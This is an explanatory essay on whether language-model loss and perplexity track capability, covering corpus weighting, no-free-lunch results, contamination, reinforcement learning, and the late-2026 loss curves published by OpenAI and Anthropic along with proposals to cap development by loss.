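Parity is unusually hard for Transformers to extend to longer strings, so this is close to a worst case. It is still a reason for caution in comparing two models' losses when the test text is less like one model's training data than the other's, since overconfidence as well as mistakes may raise that model's loss.

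### Does scale outweigh these differences?

One argument for loss is that most of these effects are small compared with that of scale. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, Llama 2's average knowledge score was 12 points higher with 70 billion parameters than with 7 billion. Overtraining lowered OLMo-1B's performance by only 2% or 3%, and Springer and colleagues saw no drop in OLMo-7B with up to 3 trillion training tokens. However, OLMo-7B had far fewer tokens per parameter, so a drop might appear with longer training.

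The Chinchilla scaling law can be used to estimate how much extra compute would close the gaps in loss between the weight-decay settings. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 210 billion training tokens, reducing the loss by 0.012 nats, the gap between the first two settings, would take about 14% more compute. Reducing it by 0.098 nats, the gap between the first and third, would take about three times the original compute. These figures are approximate because the law comes from different models with a different tokeniser. The third model still did better after fine-tuning, despite its higher loss. The researchers caution that in very large or heavily trained models, a much lower loss may matter more than the ability to adapt.

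The reply is weakest for recall. The largest Mamba model had almost seven times as many parameters as the smallest Transformer and still did worse on the longer phone books. More scale would help only if it gave the model a larger memory that it learned to use.

The reply is strongest when two models of similar design differ greatly in scale, because the difference in loss is then large and ability usually follows loss. It is much weaker for choosing between two models with similar budgets. Their losses may differ by only a few hundredths of a nat, and the weight-decay study shows that with a gap that small, a single training setting can make the model with the higher loss the more capable one.

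## What does the choice of text assume about which tasks matter?

When two models have nearly the same loss, the choice of test text can decide which one comes out ahead. Most corpora are mixtures, and the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on its parts:

loss = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

Here Lᵢ is the model's loss on part i in bits per byte, and wᵢ is that part's share of the bytes. (For loss per token, the weights are shares of the tokens, so a tokeniser that cuts code into short pieces gives code more weight.)

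In this invented example, model A is slightly better at prose and model B is clearly better at code.

| | Prose | Code | 90% prose, 10% code | 50% prose, 50% code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **0.80** | 0.50 | **0.770** | 0.650 |
| Model B | 0.82 | **0.40** | 0.778 | **0.610** |

A has the lower loss on the first mixture and B on the second. A's loss is 0.02 lower on prose and B's is 0.10 lower on code, so they tie when prose makes up five-sixths of the corpus. If one model had the lower loss on every part of the corpus, it would have the lower loss on any mixture.

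Abilities have weights too. Gaining an ability lowers the loss on a corpus by

share of the text where it helps × bits per byte it saves there

and neither number depends on how much anyone values the ability. Closing square brackets make up 2% of enwik9, the Hutter Prize's sample of Wikipedia, according to Mahoney's *About the Test Data*, because Wikipedia puts its links in brackets. Suppose a model learns to predict where links end and saves half a bit on each bracket. Its loss falls by 0.01 bits per byte. Suppose it also learns to recognise dangerous combinations of drugs, which saves 8 bits wherever it helps, but it helps on only one byte in ten million. That lowers the loss by 0.0000008 bits per byte, so the brackets count 12,500 times as much.

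Common strings also account for much of the loss on ordinary web pages. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) assembled test texts from 546 domains, such as single subreddits, programming languages and academic fields. On pages from 100 websites, 5% of the entries in a model's vocabulary accounted for about half of its total loss. The model predicted these common strings better than rare ones, but their losses added up because they occurred so often.

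### What Wikipedia, web pages and code reward

The enwik9 file contains a lot of formatting. Square brackets are its most common symbols after the space, and opening and closing brackets each occur three times as often as the word "the". Of the 243,426 article titles, 85,560 are for redirects, which only send the reader to another page. Each redirect takes 300 to 400 bytes of nearly identical markup, so together they fill about 3% of the file.

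The middle of enwik9 contains a long run of articles on American towns, which someone appears to have generated from a table of census data. Each is about 3,000 bytes long, and they are so alike that a compressor can predict much of each one from the one before. The word "Census" appears more often in enwik9 than "he". A program that detects the template has found a real pattern, but that skill would be little help in answering a question about one of the towns.

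In the Hutter Prize FAQ, Hutter defends the markup and tables in enwik9 by arguing that people produced them too, so they are part of human knowledge, and that supposedly cleaner texts did not prove better. He also says that if programs could not extract the background knowledge they need from enwik9 itself, that would show the file was not a representative sample of human knowledge.

In 2006 Mahoney tested how much the markup mattered. He removed tables and everything a reader would not see, then reduced the text to lower-case letters and spaces. Before he spelled out the numbers as words, this cut enwik8, the first tenth of enwik9, to about 70% of its original size. The best compressors reached nearly the same ratio on raw and cleaned text, and the same three programs came first, second and third on both. The order changed among lower-ranked programs. For example, ocamyd's output was 3%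 smaller than enc's on enwik8 but 5% larger on 100 megabytes of cleaned text. Mahoney had tuned the programs' settings to enwik9, which may have favoured the raw text.

Web text covers far more subjects than an encyclopedia, but a web dataset includes only what its filters keep. C4, for example, draws on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and its filters were meant to keep only natural English. Loss on C4 therefore measures very little of a model's ability to predict code or mathematical notation. It depends mostly on the model's knowledge of common topics and of how people write about them online.

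Code is much more predictable than prose. On Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)*, the open model gemma-4-31B compresses new C++ files to 3.1% of their original size, BBC news to 7.5% and fan fiction to 9.1%. A model does well on code if it can track names defined many lines earlier, recall how libraries work and infer what a function is meant to do. It also gains from having learned the authors' habits. On a private codebase like the one OpenAI uses, the company's own models may therefore have an advantage from training on similar code that other developers have never seen.

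Some valuable abilities leave little trace in any of these texts. A repository contains the finished program, but usually not the failed attempts or the conversation that revealed what the customer wanted. A published proof also omits most of the failed approaches, and someone who has only read the proof can predict its text as well as someone who can find it. Teaching, negotiating and deciding which problem to work on all involve words, but people seldom publish a full record of them.

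The language of the corpus also matters. Paloma covers only English and code. *Quantifying LLM Base Model Quality through Compression* describes a test for people who need a model that handles Danish. The test uses Danish news, Danish and English Wikipedia articles and Python code, all published after 1 January 2025. A model could do badly on this test and still be excellent for an English-speaking programmer.

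### Why no corpus is neutral

If every subject gets the same weight, the result depends on how someone divided the subjects. Paloma takes about 100,000 tokens from most of its domains for each test set. One of its sources sorts academic papers into 167 fields, so that source supplies 27% of the tokens. Uncheatable Eval's overall score is a plain average over 14 categories. Five of the categories are kinds of GitHub file, five are kinds of scientific paper, and news and fiction have one each, so code and its documentation count five times as much as news.

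The method of averaging also matters. If a model has a perplexity of 10 on one domain and 1,000 on another, averaging its losses gives an overall perplexity of 100, but averaging the perplexities gives 505. Magnusson and colleagues used the second method for some comparisons, to weight every domain equally. One of their models, trained on C4, had a perplexity of 391,171 on the scientific papers in RedPajama, and this result almost entirely determined the model's average across RedPajama's seven domains.

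There is no neutral choice of text in theory either. Testing on all possible texts, equally weighted, would favour no subject, but it would also make learning useless, because no predictor can do better on average than one that gives every symbol equal probability. This is true for much the same reason that no program can shorten every file. On random strings of 0s and 1s, for example, a model that gives 0 a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 1.74 bits per symbol, compared with 1 bit for a model that gives 0 and 1 equal probability.

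Results of this kind are known as no-free-lunch theorems. In 1996 David Wolpert proved that, averaged over all possible yes-or-no classification problems, every learning method gets 50% of unseen examples right. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a version in terms of predictive loss. If a dataset has n examples with random labels from C classes, then with probability at least 1 − δ every predictor p satisfies

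loss in bits ≥ log₂ C − (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c) ÷ n

where K(p) is the length of the shortest program for the predictor and c is a small constant. For a billion random yes-or-no labels, a predictor that takes a million bits to write down can beat the 1 bit per label of even guessing by only about 0.001 bits.

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real datasets, unlike random strings, compress well, and that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as flight delays into images, and networks designed for photographs still learned to predict the labels. GPT-3 also gave higher probability to number sequences that short formulas could produce, and this bias was stronger in its larger versions. These results are a good reason to expect one design to learn many subjects, but they don't show that, of two trained models, the one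 that predicts prose better will also predict code better.

Another approach is to give simpler texts more weight, as Solomonoff's theory does. A text's simplicity can be measured by the length of the shortest program that prints it, but that length depends on the computer that runs the program. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes two universal machines. On the more natural one, a string of zeros is simpler than a string of zeros followed by ones. On the other, the string that ends in ones is simpler, so the two machines lead to different predictions after a run of zeros.

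The usual reply is that the choice of machine matters less as the text gets longer. Any universal machine can simulate any other, so changing the machine changes a text's complexity by at most a constant, as *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains. The constant is roughly the length of the program that translates between the two machines. If that program is 100,000 bits long, it adds at most 0.0001 bits per byte to a gigabyte of text, but it could add 100 bits per byte to a kilobyte. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* concludes that the choice is a problem only for short texts, and suggests giving the predictor a large body of prior knowledge first.

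Researchers have looked for a machine that everyone could accept as natural. One attempt scored machines by how easily others could simulate them, but the calculation had no stable solution. Another idea is to allow only machines with a short translation program to and from some standard machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) points out that someone would then have to choose the standard machine.

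The reply about longer texts is of limited help for language models. Solomonoff's predictor recovers from a poor starting point because it keeps learning from the text. A finished model's parameters are fixed, so it can learn only from the passage in front of it, and testing it on ten times as much text from the same mixture only makes the measured loss more precise. The suggestion to start with prior knowledge also brings back the problem of choosing a corpus, since someone has to decide what that knowledge includes.

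### Do rankings agree anyway?

The choice of corpus would matter little if models that predicted one kind of text well also predicted the others well. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that this often happens. The researchers trained 528 models, with between 20 million and 1.7 billion parameters, on six datasets, one of which was entirely code while others contained little or none. They paired models of the same size that had trained on the same number of tokens from different datasets, and measured each model's loss on the kind of text it had trained on. The two losses followed the kind of curve that Mayilvahanan and colleagues later found between text loss and answer loss, L₁ ≈ K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁, where E₀ and E₁ are again the estimated lowest losses. The exponent κ was always between 0.88 and 1.13, so the curves were close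 to straight lines. They also gave good predictions for models trained with 20 times as much computing power.

The relationship was close enough that the researchers could train 88 models on one dataset and only eight on another, and still fit a scaling law for the second almost as well as if they had trained all 88 models on it. Fitting a law to the eight models alone gave clearly worse results.

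A formula of the same form described how models trained on one dataset performed on the others. Since each curve always rises, models trained on the same data should rank in the same order on every text, apart from noise. This agrees with the evidence that loss works best within one family of models.

However, the returns can diminish. For models trained on English web pages, the curve for code flattened as the loss on English fell. If κ is 1.5, for example, removing the first half of the excess loss on English removes 65% of the loss on code that training on English can ever remove, and removing the second half removes the other 35%. For the correct answers to benchmark questions, the curves usually bent the other way, so later improvements in training loss helped more. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that such questions resemble rare parts of the training data, which only larger or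 longer-trained models learn.

The fitted laws also imply that even a model of unlimited size, trained on unlimited text from one dataset, would have a higher loss on a second dataset than a model trained directly on that second dataset. This was true even of two fairly similar mixtures of general text. Part of the difference in loss between two developers' models may therefore come from their choice of training data and never disappear with scale.

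Magnusson and colleagues looked for such differences by training six one-billion-parameter models on about 150 billion tokens each, changing only the dataset. The three trained purely on Common Crawl had very uneven results. The C4 model, which did so badly on RedPajama's scientific papers, had a perplexity of only 14 on an overlapping set of papers from another collection. The two collections process papers differently, and RedPajama's version contains a lot of LaTeX typesetting code, so the model's very high loss there probably had more to do with format than with science. Another of the three had a perplexity of 21,652 on code in Max, a language for making music. The models whose data also included books, papers or code had no gaps this large.

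The choice of text changed which models seemed likely to do well on a benchmark. Among the six models, those with lower perplexity on C4 tended to score higher on HellaSwag, the test of choosing a sensible ending (a rank correlation of −0.77), but those with lower perplexity on RedPajama tended to score lower (+0.94). None of the 16 sources tracked all eight benchmarks well. Magnusson and colleagues warn against relying on these correlations, because they come from only six models, whose benchmark rankings changed considerably between checkpoints.

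More recent work suggests that uneven preparation causes much of the disagreement between tests. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, then fine-tuned every model on the same examples for each benchmark and ranked them again. The average agreement between two benchmarks, measured by Kendall's τ, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks put an average of 76% of model pairs in the same order before fine-tuning and 88% after.

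Fine-tuning also restored a link between loss and benchmark scores that had been weak across model families. A base model's perplexity before fine-tuning predicted its benchmark scores afterwards. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning that needs no training examples similarly improved agreement between two mathematics benchmarks.

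After the fine-tuning, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in Zhang and colleagues' scores. This factor may largely reflect scale rather than general capability, because the largest models had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. Tests that rank models similarly across such a range could still rank two models of the same size differently.

Still, one model sometimes beats a close rival on every part of the text. On the Uncheatable Eval leaderboard, gemma-4-31B has a lower loss than Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base on all five kinds of GitHub file, by 2% to 6%, so no reweighting of those five could reverse their order. Readers can check this only if the loss on each part is published, not just the average.

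### Familiarity and capability

A model can predict a text well because it is capable or because its training data resembled the text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran into this problem when they tried to measure how much of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2025 came from better data. They took a published model design and a public dataset from each year, starting with GPT-2 and OpenWebText, and trained small models using different combinations of design and dataset. They could not compare these models by their loss on a fixed text, because a model trained on OpenWebText, for example, would have an advantage on any text that resembled it.

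They instead used OLMES, an average over ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. At their largest budget, 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, better data had cut the computing power needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12.0 by 2025, and better model designs had cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they imply a factor of about 44.

Patel and Han caution that the data gains may be smaller for large models, which have room to learn from text of mixed quality. They also think the main value of new designs was to make much larger training runs possible, a benefit that experiments on small models cannot show. They trained several copies of some models because benchmark scores were noisier than loss would have been.

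Switching to benchmarks does not remove the effect of familiarity either. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) describes how developers include material relevant to benchmark tasks in pretraining. This is legitimate, unlike training on the test questions themselves, but it can make one model family look better than another merely because it was trained on more of this material. Some makers of recent datasets choose pages with a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model's performance. Part of the 12.0-fold gain may therefore come from training better suited to the kind of question in OLMES.

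Familiarity is sometimes worth measuring. A company that wants a model to work on its own code benefits from one that already knows similar code, however the model came to know it, so the loss on that code is useful to the company. But the same loss is not evidence of how quickly the model could learn an unfamiliar field. For that purpose, Zhang and colleagues' method of giving every model the same preparation is fairer, although it requires fine-tuning each model, which developers of closed models may not allow.

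### Memorised text and new text

Contamination is an extreme form of familiarity, where the test text itself is in the training data. To prevent it, Magnusson and colleagues searched their six training sets for exact copies of any test paragraph at least 13 words or symbols long, and removed every document that contained one. This removed between 0.002% and 2.8% of the documents. The search would not have caught paraphrases or translations. They did not check code, because its lines are short and often repeated, so many matches would have been coincidences.

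Outsiders cannot search a closed model's training data, so they rely on newer text, as Greene did. *Jellyfish042/uncheatable_eval* (2024), the program behind the Uncheatable Eval leaderboard, uses articles, papers and code from the previous week or two.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) tested how well 14 models compressed material from an 83-month span between 2017 and 2023, including Wikipedia, news, code and scientific papers. Many of the models did markedly worse on text from after their training data ended, though Mistral and Llama 2 declined less. The models had the most difficulty with news and code and did especially well on scientific papers.

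The project's website, LLM-Compressive's *Longitudinal Evaluation of LLMs via Data Compression*, treats a decline over time as a sign of overfitting. Overfitting is one possible cause, but changes in the world are another. Even a model that had memorised nothing would be worse at predicting the name of a new minister or a new software library. If two models have the same cutoff date, the same events are new to both, so a larger decline in one is better evidence of memorisation. If their cutoff dates differ, the newer model has an advantage on recent text that is unrelated to ability.

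Testing a model on new text rules out most memorisation, but not familiarity with that type of text. A model trained on an unusually large amount of GitHub code will also have a low loss on this week's GitHub code.

### Choosing the text to fit the tasks

If no corpus is neutral, one option is to decide which tasks matter and then look for text on which loss predicts them. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, did this in order to choose training data. They took 90 public models and measured each one's loss, in bits per byte, on text from tens of thousands of websites. Their method assumes that a model's error rate on a benchmark is

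error = f(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + noise)

where xⱼ is the model's loss on website j, θⱼ is that website's weight, and f is some increasing function. Inside the brackets is the same kind of weighted sum as the loss on a mixed corpus, except that the weights now come from the benchmark.

The weights are hard to estimate exactly because there are far more websites than models. Thrush and colleagues instead gave each website a score based on every pair of models. A pair raised the score if the model with more benchmark errors also ranked worse on the website's text, and by more when the two ranks were further apart. It lowered the score if that model ranked better. Using ranks kept a few extreme losses from distorting the result. They then took text from the highest-scoring websites until they had enough, and trained a simple classifier to find similar pages.

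The researchers tested the selection by training new models on it. At 160 million parameters, these models did better on all eight benchmarks than models trained on text chosen by DSIR, a popular method that looks for short word sequences similar to those in the benchmark, and about as well as models trained on text chosen by the best existing filter, which people had designed by hand. In later experiments with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and 22 benchmarks, the method beat that filter on lightly processed web text and roughly matched it on text that others had already filtered heavily. The researchers had registered the plan for these later experiments in advance, so they could not choose the comparison after seeing the results.

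Magnusson and colleagues warned that developers could not simply find the domains whose perplexity correlates with a favourite task and then train to lower that perplexity, since the correlation might come from a superficial overlap. Thrush and colleagues later did something close to this, and it worked, at least for small models. Training on the right text can therefore make a model better at the chosen tasks.

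The same scores could be used to build a test corpus, which would make the assumption about tasks explicit. But the benchmarks would still determine the weights, so any ability they missed would count only by accident. The scores also come from models whose developers were not competing for low loss on those websites. If developers trained heavily on text from the websites to get a better result, loss there might fall faster than the models improved, and the websites would no longer be a good test.

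## Does the loss of a base model still indicate capability after reinforcement learning?

Even on a well-chosen test text, a base model's loss may not indicate the abilities of the model people use. Developers measure loss on the base model, then change its abilities with reinforcement learning. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that show how poorly the base model's loss can indicate ability after this training.

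### OpenAI's thirteen losses

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 base models on held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. The models range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and include an unreleased internal model. Pachocki linked several of the values to abilities that appeared at about the same time.

| Base model | Log-perplexity (nats per token) | Perplexity | What came with it, according to Pachocki |
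|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further "transformative" abilities |

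In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model works through a problem in text before it answers. GPT-4 did this well enough to serve as the starting point for OpenAI's later reasoning models.

Pachocki writes that soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks a similar run of solutions could come in AI research itself as soon as 2027. But he matched abilities to losses after seeing both, and he does not know which abilities the next window will bring. Perhaps nobody is testing for them yet.

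Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, apart from a dip for the larger GPT-4.5. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity.

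### Equal losses and unequal scores

On 4 December, Kaplan replied with Anthropic's curve, which begins with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. Kaplan compared the losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index. AECI is separate from Epoch AI's index, although both give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130.

| Model | Reasons at length before answering | Loss | AECI |
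|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | Yes | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Yes | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | No | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Optional | | 140 |

The 22-point gap between GPT-4o (127) and o3 (149) on Epoch AI's scale is large. A model that improved by that much, from 127 to 149, would be expected to go from 2% to 68% on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Yet the two models' losses differ by only 0.002, and GPT-4.5 scores 12 points lower than o3 on Epoch AI's scale despite having a clearly lower loss.

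Across the four OpenAI models, the correlation between loss and index is about +0.08, which is close to zero. Among the 31 base models in Huang and colleagues' study, the correlation between loss and average score was −0.93. Kaplan uses the four models to illustrate where loss fails, so we can't infer from them how often it fails.

They also mix two kinds of model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer directly, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. Anthropic's newest model, the internal one from November, also fits this pattern. It has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a much higher index than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Loss seems to indicate capability to some extent when models have had similar later training, but not when one has had much more reinforcement learning than another.

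Ivanov tried to measure the two influences separately in 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The models had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted this formula to their scores on Epoch AI's index (ECI):

ECI = constant + b × loss of the base model + c × release date

The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. c was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), so if two models have base models with equal loss, the one released a year later should score about 7 points higher. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that improvement (52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%) did not depend on lower loss.

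The date term covers everything that improved outside base-model loss, including reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software around the model. Ivanov does not say how much of the 90% would be explained by loss alone. Among models of the same date, lower loss went with higher scores, but a score predicted from loss alone would soon be outdated.

### What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add

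Reinforcement learning comes too late to affect a base model's loss, but it can change the model's success rate enormously. In one common form, the training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model's probabilities. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best possible result gives each answer a new probability proportional to

old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

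Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.25. Training multiplies the odds of a right answer by e⁴, or about 55. A base model that is right 20% of the time becomes right 93% of the time, while one that is right 1% of the time reaches only 36%.

A better base model may still matter, partly because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes gives, and a model with lower loss may give more good ones. But the difference may barely show in the average loss.

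Chain-of-thought reasoning can also help a model by splitting a problem into steps it is likely to get right. A model that has to give the product of 47 and 86 at once may assign the correct answer, 4042, a probability of only 1%. If it can write out its working first, it can calculate 47 × 80 = 3760 and 47 × 6 = 282, then add them. If it gets each of these three steps right 95% of the time, it reaches the correct answer about 86% of the time.

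When researchers measure loss on a text that contains "47 × 86 = 4042", they need a probability for the answer immediately after the equals sign. The model has no chance to write anything in between, so its loss on the answer stays at 6.6 bits. The probability that a reasoning model eventually gives answer a to question q is instead

P(a|q) = Σ P(r|q) × P(a|q, r)

where the sum covers every chain of reasoning r that the model might write. In principle, someone could let a model reason before each token of the corpus and calculate a loss from these probabilities. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning at each position, a test text of a million tokens would require a billion tokens of output, and more than one chain per position for a good estimate.

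A reasoning model's score also depends on how much computing power it uses while answering. ARC Prize, which runs contests on Chollet's ARC puzzles, reported that o1 took 70 hours on 400 public tasks that GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes. It also pointed to an OpenAI chart in which o1's accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of this computing power. Longer reasoning therefore makes the system more capable while the base model's loss stays the same.

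Tools widen the gap further, because a model that can run a calculation doesn't need to predict the result itself. OpenAI trained o3 to reason about when and how to use tools, for instance to analyse data with Python. Raschka treats the harness, the software through which a model acts, as a third source of ability after pretraining and post-training, because it lets the model apply what it has learned.

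### Why post-training can make predictions worse

The finished model's loss on ordinary text would not show these gains either, and it could easily rise. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the probabilities of human writing, while reinforcement learning rewards it for succeeding at tasks, and these goals often differ.

In the earlier example, one in ten writers gets 47 × 86 wrong. For simplicity, we can assume they all give the same wrong answer. A base model that has learned their habits gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1. Its average loss on their answers is 0.325 nats, the lowest possible. After training that rewards correct arithmetic, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of only 0.001. It makes a hundredth as many mistakes, but its average loss on the same writers' answers more than doubles, to 0.692 nats.

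Loss also depends on the form of the text. A model trained to answer as a helpful assistant may assign high probability to an explanation after a question, whereas the next line in a forum archive is often a joke or another question. The model's loss on the forum text can therefore rise even though it understands the text as well as before. Reinforcement learning may also concentrate probability on one successful way of phrasing an answer, which raises the loss on answers phrased differently.

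Rescaling the model's confidence could remove part of the increase in loss, but not the part that comes from preferring different continuations. A higher loss after post-training is therefore weak evidence of lost ability. For the same reason, publishing the losses of ChatGPT's finished models could not correct the blind spot in OpenAI's curve.

### A bend in one curve but not in the other

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's figures two days after Pachocki published them. In that analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses by release date, leaving out the unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 nats a year, or 7.1 times as fast. Other fits give a speed-up of four to ten times.

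A model at 0.76 would reach Pachocki's next window, between 0.70 and 0.68, in about five or six months at the newer rate and in roughly three years at the older one.

However, the older rate averages one early drop and almost three years of little change, so it does not describe any particular year well. In the early drop, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, loss fell by about 0.08, roughly as much as the first line falls over its whole length. The figure of seven times compares 2026 with this average.

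If loss indicates capability, a capability index should also bend in early 2026, but neither ECI nor METR's own index, MCI, has done so. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation in a research note on 5 December, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises. They suggest that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many output tokens. Models can write as much as they need under both indices, so the indices reflect both abilities, while loss reflects only next-token prediction.

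The following invented figures show how the two could add up to a steady trend.

| Index points gained in a year | From better prediction | From better use of output tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 2026 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The explanation holds only if one kind of progress slowed down just as the other sped up, which would be a strange coincidence unless OpenAI had moved staff and computing power from one to the other. METR reviews such notes less than its reports, and its researchers offer this one as a hypothesis.

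Tests that forbid written reasoning could check the METR researchers' claim, because they remove the second column. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower base-model perplexity tend to do better on such tests. If the METR researchers are right, OpenAI's results without reasoning should have begun rising faster in early 2026, even though ECI did not.

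The indices had already begun to rise faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several kinds of curve predicted results they had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed this to reasoning models. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the ECI of OpenAI's best models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI.

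At OpenAI, the index accelerated in 2024 while loss was almost flat, and loss accelerated in 2026 while the index stayed on its trend. Using either curve to date the acceleration in the other would have given an error of more than a year.

### Was the fall in loss a lasting acceleration?

The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that METR's analysis overlooked the most ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI finally scaled up pretraining after failing to for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, almost exactly when the curve bends. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would leave time for another large training run, since outside estimates put such runs at three or four months.

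According to this explanation, OpenAI solved its problems with pretraining, applied its accumulated improvements and used computing power it could not exploit before. Loss would fall unusually fast until the company had caught up, then more slowly.

Anthropic's curve gives some support to the idea of a backlog at OpenAI. In an update to their post, Cotra and Denain write that Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. A backlog at OpenAI would explain this difference. A general speed-up in research, for example from AI systems that help develop their successors, should have affected both companies, and the smaller bend in Anthropic's curve does not rule that out.

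Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the computing power used in training. If the 2026 models lie on the old trend in that plot, OpenAI simply trained larger models. If they lie below it, the company's methods improved too.

The bend could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokeniser it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokeniser split code into 3% fewer tokens, each token would have about 3% more loss, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would be about 0.878 in the old units. Part of the plateau after GPT-4 would then come from the tokeniser change, and the true acceleration would be less than sevenfold. But OpenAI changed tokenisers in 2024, so the change can't have caused a sudden drop in 2026.

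OpenAI says that its held-out dataset is small. If the losses on single tokens were independent and had a standard deviation of 2 nats, their average would have a standard error of 0.02 nats over 10,000 tokens and 0.002 over a million. The error in comparisons between models would usually be smaller, because every model predicts the same text. The difference of 0.002 between o1 and o3 could easily be noise, but a fall from above 0.9 to about 0.76 is too large to be noise unless the dataset is tiny.

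Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Ord objects that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on a code dataset in particular. Ivanov measured the open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, and got much the same result from all three. This eases the concern about code in general, but it doesn't rule out that OpenAI's newer models have become more familiar with the company's own way of writing code.

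### A common limit on loss

Pachocki wants to use loss to control the pace of AI development. Developers would adopt a shared series of limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would go beyond each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a named milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

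The main argument for using loss is that, unlike benchmarks, it does not become less useful over time, so a limit based on it would stay meaningful for longer. Pachocki stresses that perplexity has remained the same measure for years.

The loss cannot fall below the irreducible entropy of OpenAI's test code. Nobody knows that entropy, so the table assumes three different values for it.

| Assumed floor | Share of excess loss removed between 0.91 and 0.76 | Share of the remainder removed between 0.76 and 0.69 |
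|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 25% | 15% |
| 0.50 | 37% | 27% |
| 0.65 | 58% | 64% |

If the floor is 0.30, the next window is a smaller step than the last one. If the floor is 0.65, a fall of 0.07 removes almost two-thirds of the remaining avoidable loss. Pachocki acknowledges that small improvements near the floor could correspond to large leaps. Limits equally spaced along the scale would therefore allow steps of very different sizes.

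Computing power is easier to count than loss, but loss falls whether a developer uses more computing power or uses it better. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer. A limit on training compute would have missed whatever Anthropic gained from greater efficiency. Mowshowitz quotes a METR researcher who prefers loss to compute for this reason but doubts that loss is exactly the right measure.

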